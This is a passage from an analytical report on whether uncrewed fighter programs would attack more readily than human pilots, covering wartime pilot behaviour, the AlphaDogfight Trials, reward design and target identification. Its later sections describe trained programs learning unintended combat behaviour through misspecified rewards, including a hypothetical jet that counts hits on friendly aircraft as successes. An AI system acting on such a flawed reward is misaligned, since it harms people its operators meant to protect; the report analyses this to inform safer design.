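Fear kept some fighter pilots out of combat, but many others took extreme risks to shoot down more aircraft, and envy of a comrade could make them take more risks. History therefore only partly supports the assumption that fear holds pilots back, which people make when they argue that a machine would attack more readily because it does not fear death. There is very little evidence either way about whether pilots were reluctant to kill.

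How a pilot responds to an easy shot can help show whether fear of death or reluctance to kill is holding him back. A frightened pilot may still fire at an enemy who hasn't noticed him, but a pilot who does not want to kill will pass up that shot too. Records of air combat mostly list victories and losses, so a pilot with no victories could have been frightened, unwilling, unskilled, unlucky or never near an enemy.

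### How frightened pilots behaved

Time's *The Flyer's Mind*, a report from the Second World War, describes flight surgeons reassuring airmen who had flown despite being afraid. The surgeons told them that everyone who took off on a combat mission was afraid to some degree, including veterans.

When fear kept pilots from attacking, it probably often did so before they met the enemy. Pilots who wanted to avoid combat often claimed engine trouble or a problem with their oxygen, according to Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) in *Killer Incentives*. In the Korean War, many American reservists resented their recall, and Jones writes in *U.S. Air Force Combat Psychiatry* that they refused combat missions more often because of "fear of flying". Doctors checked them for mental illness and then cleared them to fly. If they still refused, the Air Force treated the refusal as an administrative matter.

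Jones also gives American loss rates for 1944, which were 7.7 per 1,000 hours flown for strategic bombers, 3.4 for light bombers and 1.1 for fighters. A fighter pilot was in less danger per hour than a bomber crew, and his survival depended more on his own skill. Jones thinks this work requires "an almost magical sense of personal invulnerability", which lets pilots keep flying after their friends die. These loss rates don't show how many pilots held their fire.

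German pilots faced far worse odds. By May 1944 the Luftwaffe was losing 25% of its fighter pilots every month, a rate at which only about 42% would last three months. They kept flying, but this is weak evidence of courage because a pilot who refused could expect severe punishment.

### Praise for a former comrade

Ager and colleagues, who are economists, studied 5,081 German day-fighter pilots who had at least one victory claim between 1939 and 1945. The German armed forces occasionally praised a man by name in their daily bulletin, which was also broadcast on the radio. They named only 60 fighter pilots in the whole war.

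The economists studied how this praise affected the honoured pilot's former squadron mates. They left out his current squadron because those pilots faced the same weather and enemies as he did. In normal times, the former squadron mates scored 0.7 victories a month and died at a rate of 2.7% a month. When the bulletin praised a pilot they had flown with, they scored 1.4 victories a month and died at a rate of just over 4.1% a month.

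Good pilots may have had good friends, or everyone may have been busier during a big offensive. To deal with this, the economists built a comparison group:

1. They looked for pilots who had done about as well as a praised pilot but whom the bulletin never named. They matched them on their average and recent scores, on the front where they served and on whether the bulletin had named anyone else that month.
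2. They found matches for 72 of the 85 occasions of praise and gave each matched pilot an imaginary "placebo" mention.
3. They compared how the former comrades of both groups did before and after the mention, real or imaginary.

The effect of praise is then

(after − before, for comrades of praised pilots) − (after − before, for comrades of placebo pilots).

Real praise added about 0.46 victories a month, and it made a former comrade 2.1 times as likely to drop out of the records. Dropping out usually meant death, though some of these pilots were captured or badly wounded. The results were similar when the praised pilot and his former comrade were based hundreds of miles apart, so a shared battle probably doesn't explain them.

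The best pilots and the rest reacted differently:

| Pilots | Extra victories a month | Average victories a month | Risk of dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% by past score | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 times as high (could be chance) |
| Other 80% | 0.23 | 0.5 | 2.6 times as high |

Pilots reacted more strongly to a former comrade's fame than to a stranger's, even though a comrade's fame did no more for their own chances of promotion or leave. Ager and colleagues conclude that the motive was personal rivalry. They include an anecdote about Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland, who were almost level on victories during the Battle of Britain. Mölders agreed to attend three days of meetings in Berlin only if Galland was also grounded for three days. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, accepted the condition.

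Part of the effect came from flying more combat missions. Flight logs survive for 14 pilots whose former comrade was praised, and the share of their flights that were combat missions initially rose from between 50% and 60% to more than 75%. Ager and colleagues argue that pilots also took more risks in each fight, because losses rose relative to the number of days on which a pilot scored. This argument is less convincing, because that ratio would also rise if pilots flew more missions without scoring, even if each mission were no more dangerous.

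Still, the findings are good evidence that the desire for status can outweigh fear. They also imply that pilots had been holding back before the praise. Fear for their lives is a likely reason, although tiredness is another. Holding back had been sensible for the less skilled 80%. When they stopped, they gained roughly one extra victory every four months, at a much higher risk of death.

The study provides almost no evidence about reluctance to kill. It included only pilots who had already claimed a victory, which excluded any who could not bring themselves to shoot.

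### A few pilots, most of the victories

Writers on air combat often repeat that a small number of pilots made most of the kills, and some infer that the others did not really try. In an early version of the first claim, the analyst H. Weiss wrote that a few aces (pilots with at least five victories) had been responsible for most of the kills in every war with extensive air combat. *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (Millikan and Frick, 1970) reproduces part of his paper. Weiss's references on aces include popular histories such as Gene Gurney's *Five Down and Glory*.

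Better data broadly support the claim about scores. In the German records from the Second World War, the top 5% of pilots had 43% of the victories. The true concentration was even greater, because most German fighter pilots never claimed a victory and so are not in the sample. *Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, uses records of 2,894 German fighter pilots from the First World War. Its counts imply that the top 5% had 49% of the victories and that the aces, who were 14% of the pilots, had 75%. More than half of the pilots (1,567) had none.

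Victory counts are also unreliable. John Stillion's *Trends in Air to Air Combat* (2015) compares American claims in Korea with Soviet records for December 1950 to July 1951. F-86 pilots claimed 45 victories, but the Soviets lost only 19 MiGs in combat. Soviet pilots exaggerated slightly more. False claims would distort the ranking of pilots if some pilots exaggerated more than others.

The inference about willingness is much weaker, because chance alone makes scores very uneven. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted 6,759 victories and 810 defeats, meaning pilots killed or captured, so the average chance of defeat in a recorded fight was

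r = 810 / (6,759 + 810) ≈ 0.107.

If all pilots were equally good and fought until they lost, with probability r of losing each fight, the probability of finishing with exactly n victories would be (1 − r)ⁿr. The top 5% would have about 21% of all victories without being any braver or better than the others. There would be a 29% chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots reached 80, the score of Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron". With a more detailed model that allowed skill to vary, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that Richthofen was probably only in the top 27% for skill.

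Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that the top aces owed their scores mostly to luck. That may be right for the order among the leading aces, but 21% is far below 49%. Differences in skill, aircraft, time at the front and willingness to fight could account for some of the gap, and a list of scores doesn't show how much each contributed. Many pilots never had much chance to build a score. Of the 1,567 without a victory, 434 were killed or captured first. Simkin and Roychowdhury write that many pilots "did not even look for a fight", and mention more than 800 who never scored and were never wounded or shot down. But many surviving pilots with low scores had joined shortly before the war ended, so this is also weak evidence of avoidance.

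Skill is easier to see in the losses. Weiss calculated the chance that a pilot would be killed in each "decisive combat", a fight in which he scored a kill or died. That chance fell steeply over the first five such fights and settled at about 2% after roughly ten. Weiss thought the weaker pilots had died early. Millikan and Frick objected that the survivors might have learned from experience, and that Weiss could not tell from his data which explanation was right.

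Weiss also built a model in which 10% of new pilots were "Hawks" and the rest "Doves". Hawks always shot down Doves, and two Doves who met did each other no harm. He assumed these proportions and outcomes, so the model is not evidence about pilots' temperament. Later researchers did not settle which traits matter either. *An Air Combat Effectiveness Study (ACES) Program* identified 45 factors that might predict success in air combat, but military selection programmes adequately measured only ten of them.

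### The claim that many F-86 pilots never fired

Another popular claim is that many American F-86 pilots in Korea never fired their guns. People who repeat it sometimes cite a 1956 article by Sparks and Neiss. Millikan and Frick, who used the official statistics on the Korean air war, reported that those statistics contained no data on individual pilots' experience, so the claim is best treated as unverified.

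Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the pilots were afraid or unwilling. The official summary lists 14,916 air-to-air encounters and 900 enemy aircraft destroyed, or about one for every 17 encounters. Successes also came in clusters, with many uneventful flights between them. Suppose a pilot flies 100 missions and has a 1% chance on each of getting into a position to fire. The chance that he never gets into position is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how a willing pilot could easily have gone home without firing.

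Whether a pilot fired also depended on his place in the formation. Fighters usually flew in pairs, in which the leader attacked while the wingman watched for enemies behind them, so a wingman might do his job perfectly and never shoot. This may help explain why the pilots who destroyed MiGs were significantly older than combat pilots in general, with 68% of them over 28. Older pilots were more likely to lead, although they also tended to have more experience.

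Some pilots broke the rules to find a target. American pilots were forbidden to cross into China, where the MiGs had their bases. Werrell, in *Air Superiority in Korea*, a lecture based partly on interviews with about sixty F-86 pilots, estimates that probably half of the F-86 aces claimed at least one MiG over China. He has no documents to prove this, but he found that many commanders tolerated the flights and some led them. One general scolded a group commander about the flights, then came back and told him that if he was going to fly into China, he should at least switch off the device that identified his aircraft to American radar.

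One of the pilots, Dolph Overton, used a ground radar to work out where the MiGs came in to land. He then circled there and shot down five in four days. The Air Force sent him home and took away his medals and victory credits, but Werrell knows of only two other pilots who were punished. Another ace, James Jabara, should have abandoned a mission in May 1951 because one of his fuel tanks would not drop. He stayed, shot down two MiGs and became the first American jet ace. (This eagerness could be dangerous to friends as well. HistoryNet describes Jabara firing nine bursts into another American F-86.)

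These men were unusually successful, so they are poor evidence about the average pilot. But they show that neither fear nor a direct order reliably restrained pilots who wanted victories, especially when their commanders wanted victories too.

A similar claim about infantry has been disputed. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than about a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. The figure became famous as evidence that people naturally resist killing. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller argued that Marshall had probably never collected the data he would have needed. Marshall could still have been right that many soldiers did not fire, but his percentage is not evidence of it, and it cannot substitute for the missing evidence about pilots.

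### When fear makes a pilot shoot

Fear for his own life can also make a pilot shoot sooner. A pilot with plenty of fuel and a distant opponent can leave, but one who expects to be hit by a missile if he turns away may decide that attacking is safest.

On 4 January 1989, two US Navy F-14s met two Libyan MiG-23s over the Mediterranean. The American crews changed course several times, and each time the MiGs turned back towards them. The F-14s fired first and shot down both MiGs. The United States called this self-defence, while Libya said its aircraft were unarmed and on a routine flight. The Americans had been trained to treat such manoeuvres as threatening, so it is hard to know how much fear contributed. But they said they fired because they were in danger, and crews who were not at risk could have waited longer.

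Reluctance to kill, unlike fear, makes a pilot less likely to fire whether or not he is in danger. The best-known example is Franz Stigler, a German ace who caught up with a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. He could see the wounded crew, flew alongside them and let them go. The bomber posed little danger to him, so fear is an unlikely explanation. This one case doesn't show how common such mercy was, especially since Stigler was close enough to see the people he would have killed.

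### From guns to missiles

Most of this evidence comes from air combat with guns. A pilot with guns had to get within a few hundred metres of his target and usually stay behind it, so deciding to attack was almost the same as deciding to risk his life. A pilot with long-range missiles can fire from tens of kilometres away and then turn back. Fear may therefore affect when a pilot fires more than whether he fires. A frightened pilot might fire from too far away and leave, so the number of missiles he fired could make him seem aggressive even if few of them hit.

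Reluctance to kill probably matters less at that distance, but that is a guess. Jones found essentially no psychiatric literature on US Air Force crews in Vietnam and no significant publications from later American air operations up to the 1991 Gulf War. When Millikan and Frick looked at the Vietnam data in 1970, they had the results of individual fights but no published history of each pilot's earlier ones, so they could not tell whether past fights had made a pilot better or more cautious.

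The findings about rivalry and opportunity seem more likely to carry over, since air forces still reward success and pilots still have to encounter an enemy before they can shoot. An uncrewed jet would feel neither fear nor rivalry, so it might attack more readily than a frightened pilot but less readily than an ambitious one.

Exercises could supply some of the missing evidence. Air forces already record them in detail, so researchers could measure how long each pilot waited after first having a good shot and then ask why. This would help distinguish doubt about the target from lack of opportunity. It would reveal much less about fear of death or reluctance to kill, because the pilots know the missiles are simulated.

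## What makes a machine more or less ready to attack

How readily a trained program attacks depends mostly on the rewards its engineers used and on what its simulator left out. The best-known evidence comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, where one program attacked so aggressively that a senior Pentagon official attributed its success to a lack of concern for its own survival.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

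DARPA gave eight teams about a year to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight with guns only. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran it. The final lasted three days in August 2020. The programs fought opponents that the laboratory had written, then each other, and the best four went into a knockout round. The winner then fought a human pilot.

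That winner came from Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees. Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) calls the program Falco. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reports that Falco turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight and fired as the two aircraft closed head-on. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within about 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. Against other programs it scored 213 kills and lost 16 times, a win rate of about 93%. It beat Lockheed Martin's program by 16 to 4 in the last round.

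On 20 August the program faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. The program won all five fights. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the program and none by the pilot. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the head-on attacks, but he survived the first few passes only in the fifth fight.

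According to Seapower, Mark Lewis, the Pentagon's acting deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said three weeks later that the program did so well because it "wasn't so concerned about self-preservation" and would do things a human pilot wouldn't.

The Center for Public Integrity reports that pilots in training may not normally come within 500 feet of each other or face each other directly. Attacking at very close range risks a collision, and a pilot who destroys an enemy may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine. A pilot who wants to survive therefore has good reason to avoid such an attack.

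But Banger was wearing a headset and could not be hurt either. If he was cautious, it was probably from habit. The squadron commander points out that training rules forbid gun attacks from the front, so most pilots never practise them, whereas Heron's program had trained on them repeatedly.

The program's record is also weak evidence that it gave no weight to its own survival. The surest way to survive a gun duel is to destroy the other aircraft quickly, so a program that gave survival a high weight might have fought in much the same way.

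Precise aim is a strong rival explanation. The squadron commander estimates that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to judge range and lead, fire, and avoid hitting the other aircraft. The program did this several times. In Aviation Today (2020), the Heron engineer Benjamin Bell says his program adjusted its controls only about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about fifty times. It therefore needed a path that would reliably keep the opponent in its sights for the next three seconds. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called its aim "superhuman". DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) mentions both precision and aggression.

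The simulator also gave the program the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor errors. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. The laboratory designed Banger's display to give him matching information, but he still had to read it and turn it into movements of the stick.

The scoring also helped the software. *The Future of Air Warfare*, a commentary from the American defence think tank CSBA, argues that with perfect data, reaction time decided the kills at close quarters, which gave software an inherent advantage. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

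The most useful comparison is with Lockheed's program, which came second. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was trained with penalties for being in an opponent's sights. It tended to break off its attack at very close range, where Heron's program kept going, though it still risked some head-on shots. It also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. A program could evidently beat an expert in this simulator without Heron's extreme tactics, so aim and information explain Heron's result against the human pilot better than a lack of self-preservation does.

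### Why a head-on pass paid

The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). If d is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500.

This is zero at 3,000 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. Closer than 500 feet, the aircraft did no damage.

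Suppose two jets fly at each other and the distance between them shrinks by v feet every second. They cross the scoring zone in 2,500/v seconds, and the average damage rate on the way is one half. A perfectly aimed pass therefore does total damage of

½ × 2,500 / v = 1,250 / v.

If each aircraft starts with one unit of health and v is 1,250 feet (381 metres) per second, one perfect pass destroys the opponent in two seconds. A slower pass destroys it before the pass ends.

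Fighter pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot and the opponent can't shoot back, but this can take a long turning fight. A head-on pass exposes both aircraft to each other's fire, so two equally good shots have even odds of winning. A program that aims much better than its opponent is very likely to win the pass, which ends the fight before the opponent can try cleverer tactics.

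The simulator also seems to have made the pass safer than it would be in the air. Under the rules Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft could lose by taking gun damage or by flying below 1,000 feet, but the rules do not mention collisions or debris. If the simulator did not penalise near misses, a program had no incentive to learn to avoid them, however heavily its designers penalised being shot.

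The trials had no trigger, and an aircraft "fired" by pointing its nose at a target in range. Every other aircraft was an enemy, and as the squadron commander notes, rules of engagement played no part. The trials are therefore evidence of how much danger a program will accept to attack, but not of whether it would shoot at an aircraft it could not identify.

### Two ways to train a shooter

Lockheed's program consisted of four smaller programs. Three could each fly the whole fight, and the fourth selected which of them would fly, updating its selection ten times a second. The engineers trained one of the three to get behind its opponent and called the other two the "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter".

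The engineers stopped rewarding both shooters for being behind the opponent and instead rewarded them for pointing at it from any direction. As a result, both learned to attack head-on, without the engineers having to give less weight to either shooter's survival.

The shooters differed in how their rewards changed with distance. The numbers below are the multipliers that Pope and colleagues used.

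| | Conservative shooter | Aggressive shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for having the opponent in its sights | 3 at every distance | Rises from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet |
| Penalty for being in the opponent's sights | 3 at every distance | Rises from 2 at 4,100 feet to 4 at 400 feet |
| Typical behaviour | Holds a position from which it can keep scoring, even if each shot does little damage | Goes for the most damaging shots, even if they leave it open to a counterattack |

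The aggressive shooter also had a penalty for being shot at, and at close range that penalty was higher than the conservative shooter's. It took more risks because it was rewarded more for closing in and penalised less when a distant opponent aimed at it. An official who asked only whether the engineers had penalised the loss of the aircraft would have got much the same answer for both programs.

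The aggressive shooter did not always win more often than the conservative one. Against the two most aggressive versions of the combined program, the conservative shooter won about 28 fights in 100 and the aggressive shooter about 19. Against the three most defensive versions, each won about 22 in 100. Some of the gap in the first comparison may be chance, and one version belonged to both groups of opponents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an air force will always want the most aggressive program it can train.

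The engineers built 13 versions of the combined program and tested each in 300 fights. They measured aggression by victories with the gun and defensive ability by losses. Based on totals from the published results, the version they entered in the final had the most gun victories (183) and the fewest losses (57), although another came close with 178 and 58.

A program can attack often and still protect itself well by waiting for favourable moments and then attacking hard. Pope and colleagues describe the fourth program as choosing among the others according to the position and the opponent. A single label such as "aggressive" is little help in predicting how such a program will behave in a particular situation.

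### A penalty that does the work of fear

Long-range combat gives a program more opportunity to hold back. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, trained pairs of simulated jets to fight other pairs with missiles. Each jet carried four. The reward had three parts:

- **The result.** A victory earned 1,000, a defeat cost 1,000 and a draw counted as zero.
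- **Position.** At each step, a jet earned a little for pointing at the nearest enemy and getting closer to it.
- **Danger.** While a missile was approaching, the jet paid a "survival penalty" that grew as the missile came nearer.

A simple calculation shows how the penalty for defeat can take the place of fear. Suppose that a program can stay out of a fight and score zero, or attack and win with probability p. Call the penalty for defeat D. If a fight always has a winner, attacking pays on average when

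1,000p − D(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > D / (1,000 + D).

With D at 1,000, the program should attack when its chance of winning is above 50%. Raising D to 3,000 lifts that threshold to 75%, and cutting D to 250 lowers it to 20%. The program has no feelings, but a pilot flying against it might think these changes had made it braver or more timid.

The danger penalty can have a similar effect within a fight. In one fight, which Li and colleagues chose as an illustration, the trained jets evade missiles at medium to long range, turn back towards the enemy as the threat fades, and launch their own missiles at close range. Although the program has no life to protect, it acted as a sensible pilot might.

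A pilot and this program would still weigh the loss of their own aircraft differently. The 1,000 points depend on the team's result, so a team that loses one jet but destroys both enemies wins and receives the full reward. Training could therefore teach a jet to draw fire so that its partner can attack. A human wingman might do the same, but few would consider their own death a minor loss.

The rules could also teach the jets to run away. If the fight reaches 15 minutes, the team with more surviving aircraft wins. A pair that is one jet ahead after ten minutes has little to gain from attacking again and could keep its distance. Someone watching might call the decoy heroic and the fleeing pair cowardly, although the same reward function could produce both behaviours.

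Li and colleagues' reward has no term for shooting down the wrong aircraft. The simulation didn't require one, because every aircraft belonged to one of two sides and each jet received data on the nearest enemy.

### What a mistake costs

A reward for real patrols would need to include such mistakes. One way to score a possible shot is

pV − qC − eW.

Here p is the chance of destroying a real enemy and V is the value of doing so. The chance of losing one's own aircraft is q, and C is the cost of that loss. The chance of a wrongful shoot-down is e, and W is its cost. (In the earlier formula for the certainty needed to fire, C stood for the cost of a wrongful shoot-down.)

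Imagine a fighter that has detected an unknown aircraft. It can fire now, move closer to identify the aircraft and then attack if it is hostile, or withdraw. Let V be 1 and W be 10, and give withdrawal a score of zero. The chances are:

- **Fire now:** p = 0.6, q = 0.3, e = 0.1.
- **Identify first:** p = 0.6, q = 0.5, e = 0.02.

Waiting to identify the target cuts the risk of a mistake from one in ten to one in fifty, but exposes the fighter to more danger. Suppose C is 3 with a pilot aboard and 0.3 with nobody aboard. With a pilot, firing now scores 0.6 − 0.9 − 1.0 = −1.3 and identifying first scores 0.6 − 1.5 − 0.2 = −1.1, so both are worse than leaving. The table also includes an uncrewed jet whose designers assign no penalty to mistakes.

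| Aircraft | C | W | Fire now | Identify first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard | 3 | 10 | −1.3 | −1.1 | Withdraw |
| Uncrewed | 0.3 | 10 | −0.49 | +0.25 | Identify, then attack |
| Uncrewed | 0.3 | 0 | +0.51 | +0.45 | Fire at once |

All these numbers are invented, but they help to explain why people who agree that machines are fearless can expect opposite behaviour from them. The second row is the case Arkin has in mind, in which an expendable jet takes the time to look. The third row is the case his critics fear, in which the jet shoots instead of waiting. The designers gave the same low weight to the loss of the jet in both cases, but different weights to error.

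Waiting to identify the target reduces the expected harm from mistakes by 0.08W and raises the expected harm from losing the aircraft by 0.2C. Identifying first is therefore better than firing now when W is more than 2.5 times C, which for the uncrewed jet means a W above 0.75. When W is above 22.5, even the remaining one-in-fifty risk of a mistake is too high and the jet should withdraw.

In 1,000 encounters like the one in the example, the pilot withdraws and shoots down nobody by mistake, while the patient uncrewed jet makes about 20 wrongful shoot-downs and the hasty one about 100. A low penalty for its own loss makes the jet attack in a situation that a pilot would have left, even when the penalty for error is high enough to make it look first. However, the pilot's withdrawal lets about 600 enemies escape that either jet would have destroyed.

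Withdrawing could score worse than −1.1 if it left a city open to attack, and the pilot should then identify first as well. But identifying first is the best choice only if moving closer reduces e enough. If e fell only from 0.1 to 0.08, identifying first would score −0.35 for the uncrewed jet with a W of 10, which is better than firing now but worse than withdrawing.

### Who sets the numbers

In published research, engineers mostly set the numbers by trying values and keeping those that work. Li and colleagues, for example, say they chose the weights of the three parts of their reward "empirically". This is a normal way to tune a program, but engineers usually judge the values by whether the program wins simulated fights.

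*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) is a free simulator for training computer programs in long-range air combat. Users can set separate weights for survival, missile launches, evading missiles, winning and other parts of the reward, or switch a part off by setting its weight to zero. By default, the trained program decides when to fire, and the simulator chooses the target from the enemies it is tracking. The list of penalties does not include one for misidentifying an aircraft.

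These are research tools, and an air force may train its own jets quite differently in secret. Still, the way people compare programs can reduce the penalty for mistaken attacks without anyone intending it. Lockheed's engineers picked their final version by subtracting losses from wins, which was reasonable in a contest where every other aircraft was hostile. If a military team used the same measure, a version that took time to identify its targets might lose a few more fights and score lower. The team might then discard it, even though the checks that caused those losses would also help it avoid shooting down airliners.

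Adding a large W to the reward would not fix this by itself, because in a simulator that contains only enemies, e is always zero and so is eW. The engineers would need to add airliners, friendly aircraft with broken transponders and sensors that sometimes give wrong readings, and these would have to appear often enough to affect training. If an airliner appears in one encounter out of 10,000 and W is 10, a program that shoots at everything loses an average of only 0.001 per encounter for shooting down airliners, so training would do very little to change its behaviour. The engineers could increase this penalty by raising W or by including many more airliners than a real patrol would meet.

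Commanders and lawyers are better placed than engineers to decide how much a mistake should count, but they need to see the choice in a form they can argue about. A W of 10 and a C of 0.3 imply that the air force would give up about 33 jets to avoid one wrongful shoot-down. At roughly $28 million each, those jets would cost about $930 million. A general may think that is too high or too low, but can understand it. Anyone who didn't build the program would learn much less from the weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in Li and colleagues' reward.

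An air force could also put a fixed limit outside the trained program, like Arkin's proposed governor, to block any shot when the identification is too uncertain. This is probably safer than relying on W alone, because training can't weaken the limit. But the limit controls only the missile, so a program trained to close in aggressively would still do so before it was allowed to shoot.

### When a program learns something else

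Even well-chosen numbers don't guarantee the intended behaviour. A program rewarded only for winning may take a very long time to learn anything, so engineers often add smaller rewards for steps that seem useful, such as pointing at the enemy. DeMay and colleagues warn that this practice, called reward shaping, is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour.

Training may have made Lockheed's program less ready to attack in its defeat by Heron. During training, the engineers gave the aircraft ten times their normal health so that fights would last longer and provide more practice at firing and evading. In the contest, many fights ended in the first exchange. Pope and colleagues suspect that the longer training fights led their program to favour a good position for the next pass over damage in the current one. They had also not given the program data on how much health its opponent had left.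 They write that they "inadvertently" trained it to give away near victories.

The effect of such a change is hard to predict. Lockheed's engineers think that giving an aircraft ten times the health made their program hold back, although it might be expected to make a program reckless because each hit is less serious.

In the final, Lockheed's program scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It seemed to stop attacking when the aircraft were within 800 feet of each other. Under the simulator's rule, a perfectly aimed head-on pass does about 23% of its damage between 800 and 500 feet. Heron's program often won with only a little health remaining, so not attacking at that range could easily have decided a fight.

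The published reward formula suggests another reason for breaking off. It includes a factor that reduces the reward for aiming at the opponent when the range is short. At 800 feet this factor has fallen to about 2% of its full value, while the corresponding factor in the penalty for being in the opponent's sights is still close to full. The contest still awarded damage of 0.88 per second at that distance. If the formula is printed as the engineers used it, turning away served the program's reward, even though the contest awarded damage fastest at close range.

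The kind of error that made this program too cautious in a game could also make an armed jet too aggressive. For instance, if its designers penalised missiles that miss but forgot to penalise missiles that hit friendly aircraft, training would count a hit on a friendly aircraft as a success.

Behaviour can change even when the reward stays the same. Lockheed's engineers found that the same program, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. The program acted 50 times a second, and the differences built up until some fights had a different winner. The engineers retrained everything with the inputs cut to six decimal places and the actions to two.

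Sun and Tan found a much larger effect when they moved a program between aircraft. The program chose headings, altitudes, speeds and when to fire, while separate software worked the controls. They trained it only on a simulated F-16, then tested it in a simulated F-22 without changing what it had learned about when to attack. It won 80% of its fights when the control software was adapted to the F-22, and none when the software kept its F-16 settings.

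The opponent also affects how ready a machine is to attack. Li and colleagues trained one version of their program against opponents of fixed difficulty. It reached a high win rate, but they say this was mainly because it had specialised in beating a single strategy. An enemy air force will avoid flying like the training opponents if it can, and may look for manoeuvres that provoke a jet into wasting missiles or breaking off.

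An air force that sets W at 10 therefore can't assume that the program will be as restrained as intended. It would have to measure how often the finished program, running on the computer and aircraft it will be used with, fires at airliners and friendly jets in situations it wasn't trained on. It would have to repeat the measurement after each software update, because a version that wins more fights may do so by waiting less before it fires.

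## Whether machines would identify targets better than pilots do

Machines will probably recognise aircraft types better than pilots do when the radar or camera signal is clear. This advantage is limited, because in the best-documented wrongful shoot-downs the signal was missing or misleading, or the correct identification was on someone else's screen. There is also little evidence that machines can judge what the other pilot intends.

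### How crews identify an aircraft

The quickest way to identify an aircraft is with an electronic query. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies automatically. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by congressional auditors, American aircraft over Iraq in 1994 used several kinds of code. The simplest had only 32 settings, and the most reliable was encrypted.

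A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, the crew may have set the wrong code, or the aircraft may be an airliner with no military codes at all. (Airliners answer civil queries, but anyone can imitate those replies because they are not encrypted.)

How strongly silence suggests an enemy depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose enemies never reply and friends fail to reply 2% of the time. Silence is then 1 / 0.02 = 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If a fault blocks 90% of friendly replies, the ratio drops to 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and silence is almost useless as evidence. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat silence as strong evidence.

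A fighter's radar can also help identify an aircraft by its engine. The spinning blades of a jet engine make the radar echo vary at a frequency equal to the number of blades times the engine's revolutions per second. A fan with 38 blades turning 100 times a second would produce a pattern at 3,800 hertz, which a computer can look up in a library of known engines. This works best from the front or back, because the fuselage hides the blades from the side, but a curved air intake can hide them from the front too. Some quite different aircraft also share an engine, so a match may not be enough to tell them apart.

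Flight plans show where friendly and civilian aircraft should be, so they fail to identify a flight that is unlisted or off its route. Behaviour is even more ambiguous, because an attacker may descend towards friendly defences just as a friendly pilot does when returning to land.

Finally, a pilot can try to identify an aircraft by eye. The human eye can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is roughly 3 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres. At that distance, a 15-metre fighter looks about five distinguishable spots long, and its markings are invisible. A camera with a powerful lens does much better, but cloud blocks the view of both the eye and the camera. Flying closer takes time and puts the pilot's own aircraft in danger.

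### Why half the alarms can be wrong

When few aircraft are hostile, even an accurate classifier is wrong about many of the aircraft it flags. Suppose an air force tracks 1,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile, and its classifier is right 99% of the time about both kinds. On average, it flags 9.9 of the hostile aircraft and 1% of the other 990, which is also 9.9, so half its alarms are false.

In terms of odds,

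odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of enemies flagged / share of others flagged).

If 10 of 1,000 aircraft are enemies, and a classifier detects 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others, the odds that an alarm is right are 10/990 × 0.99/0.01 = 1, or even. Even if the classifier caught every enemy, about half its alarms would still be wrong. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, about 91% of its alarms would be right.

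The answer also changes with the situation:

| Situation | Hostile aircraft per 1,000 | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense peacetime | 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| Tense peacetime, better classifier | 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Open war | 300 | 1% | 297 | 7 | 98% |
| Open war, near a friendly base | 1 | 1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9% |

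When a classifier labels an aircraft hostile, it is more likely to be right over a battle, where many aircraft are hostile, than near a friendly runway, where few are. A commander who tested it over a battle and then used it near a runway would greatly overestimate how far to trust it. Even in open war, few aircraft may be hostile. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so nearly every aircraft in the sky belonged to the coalition.

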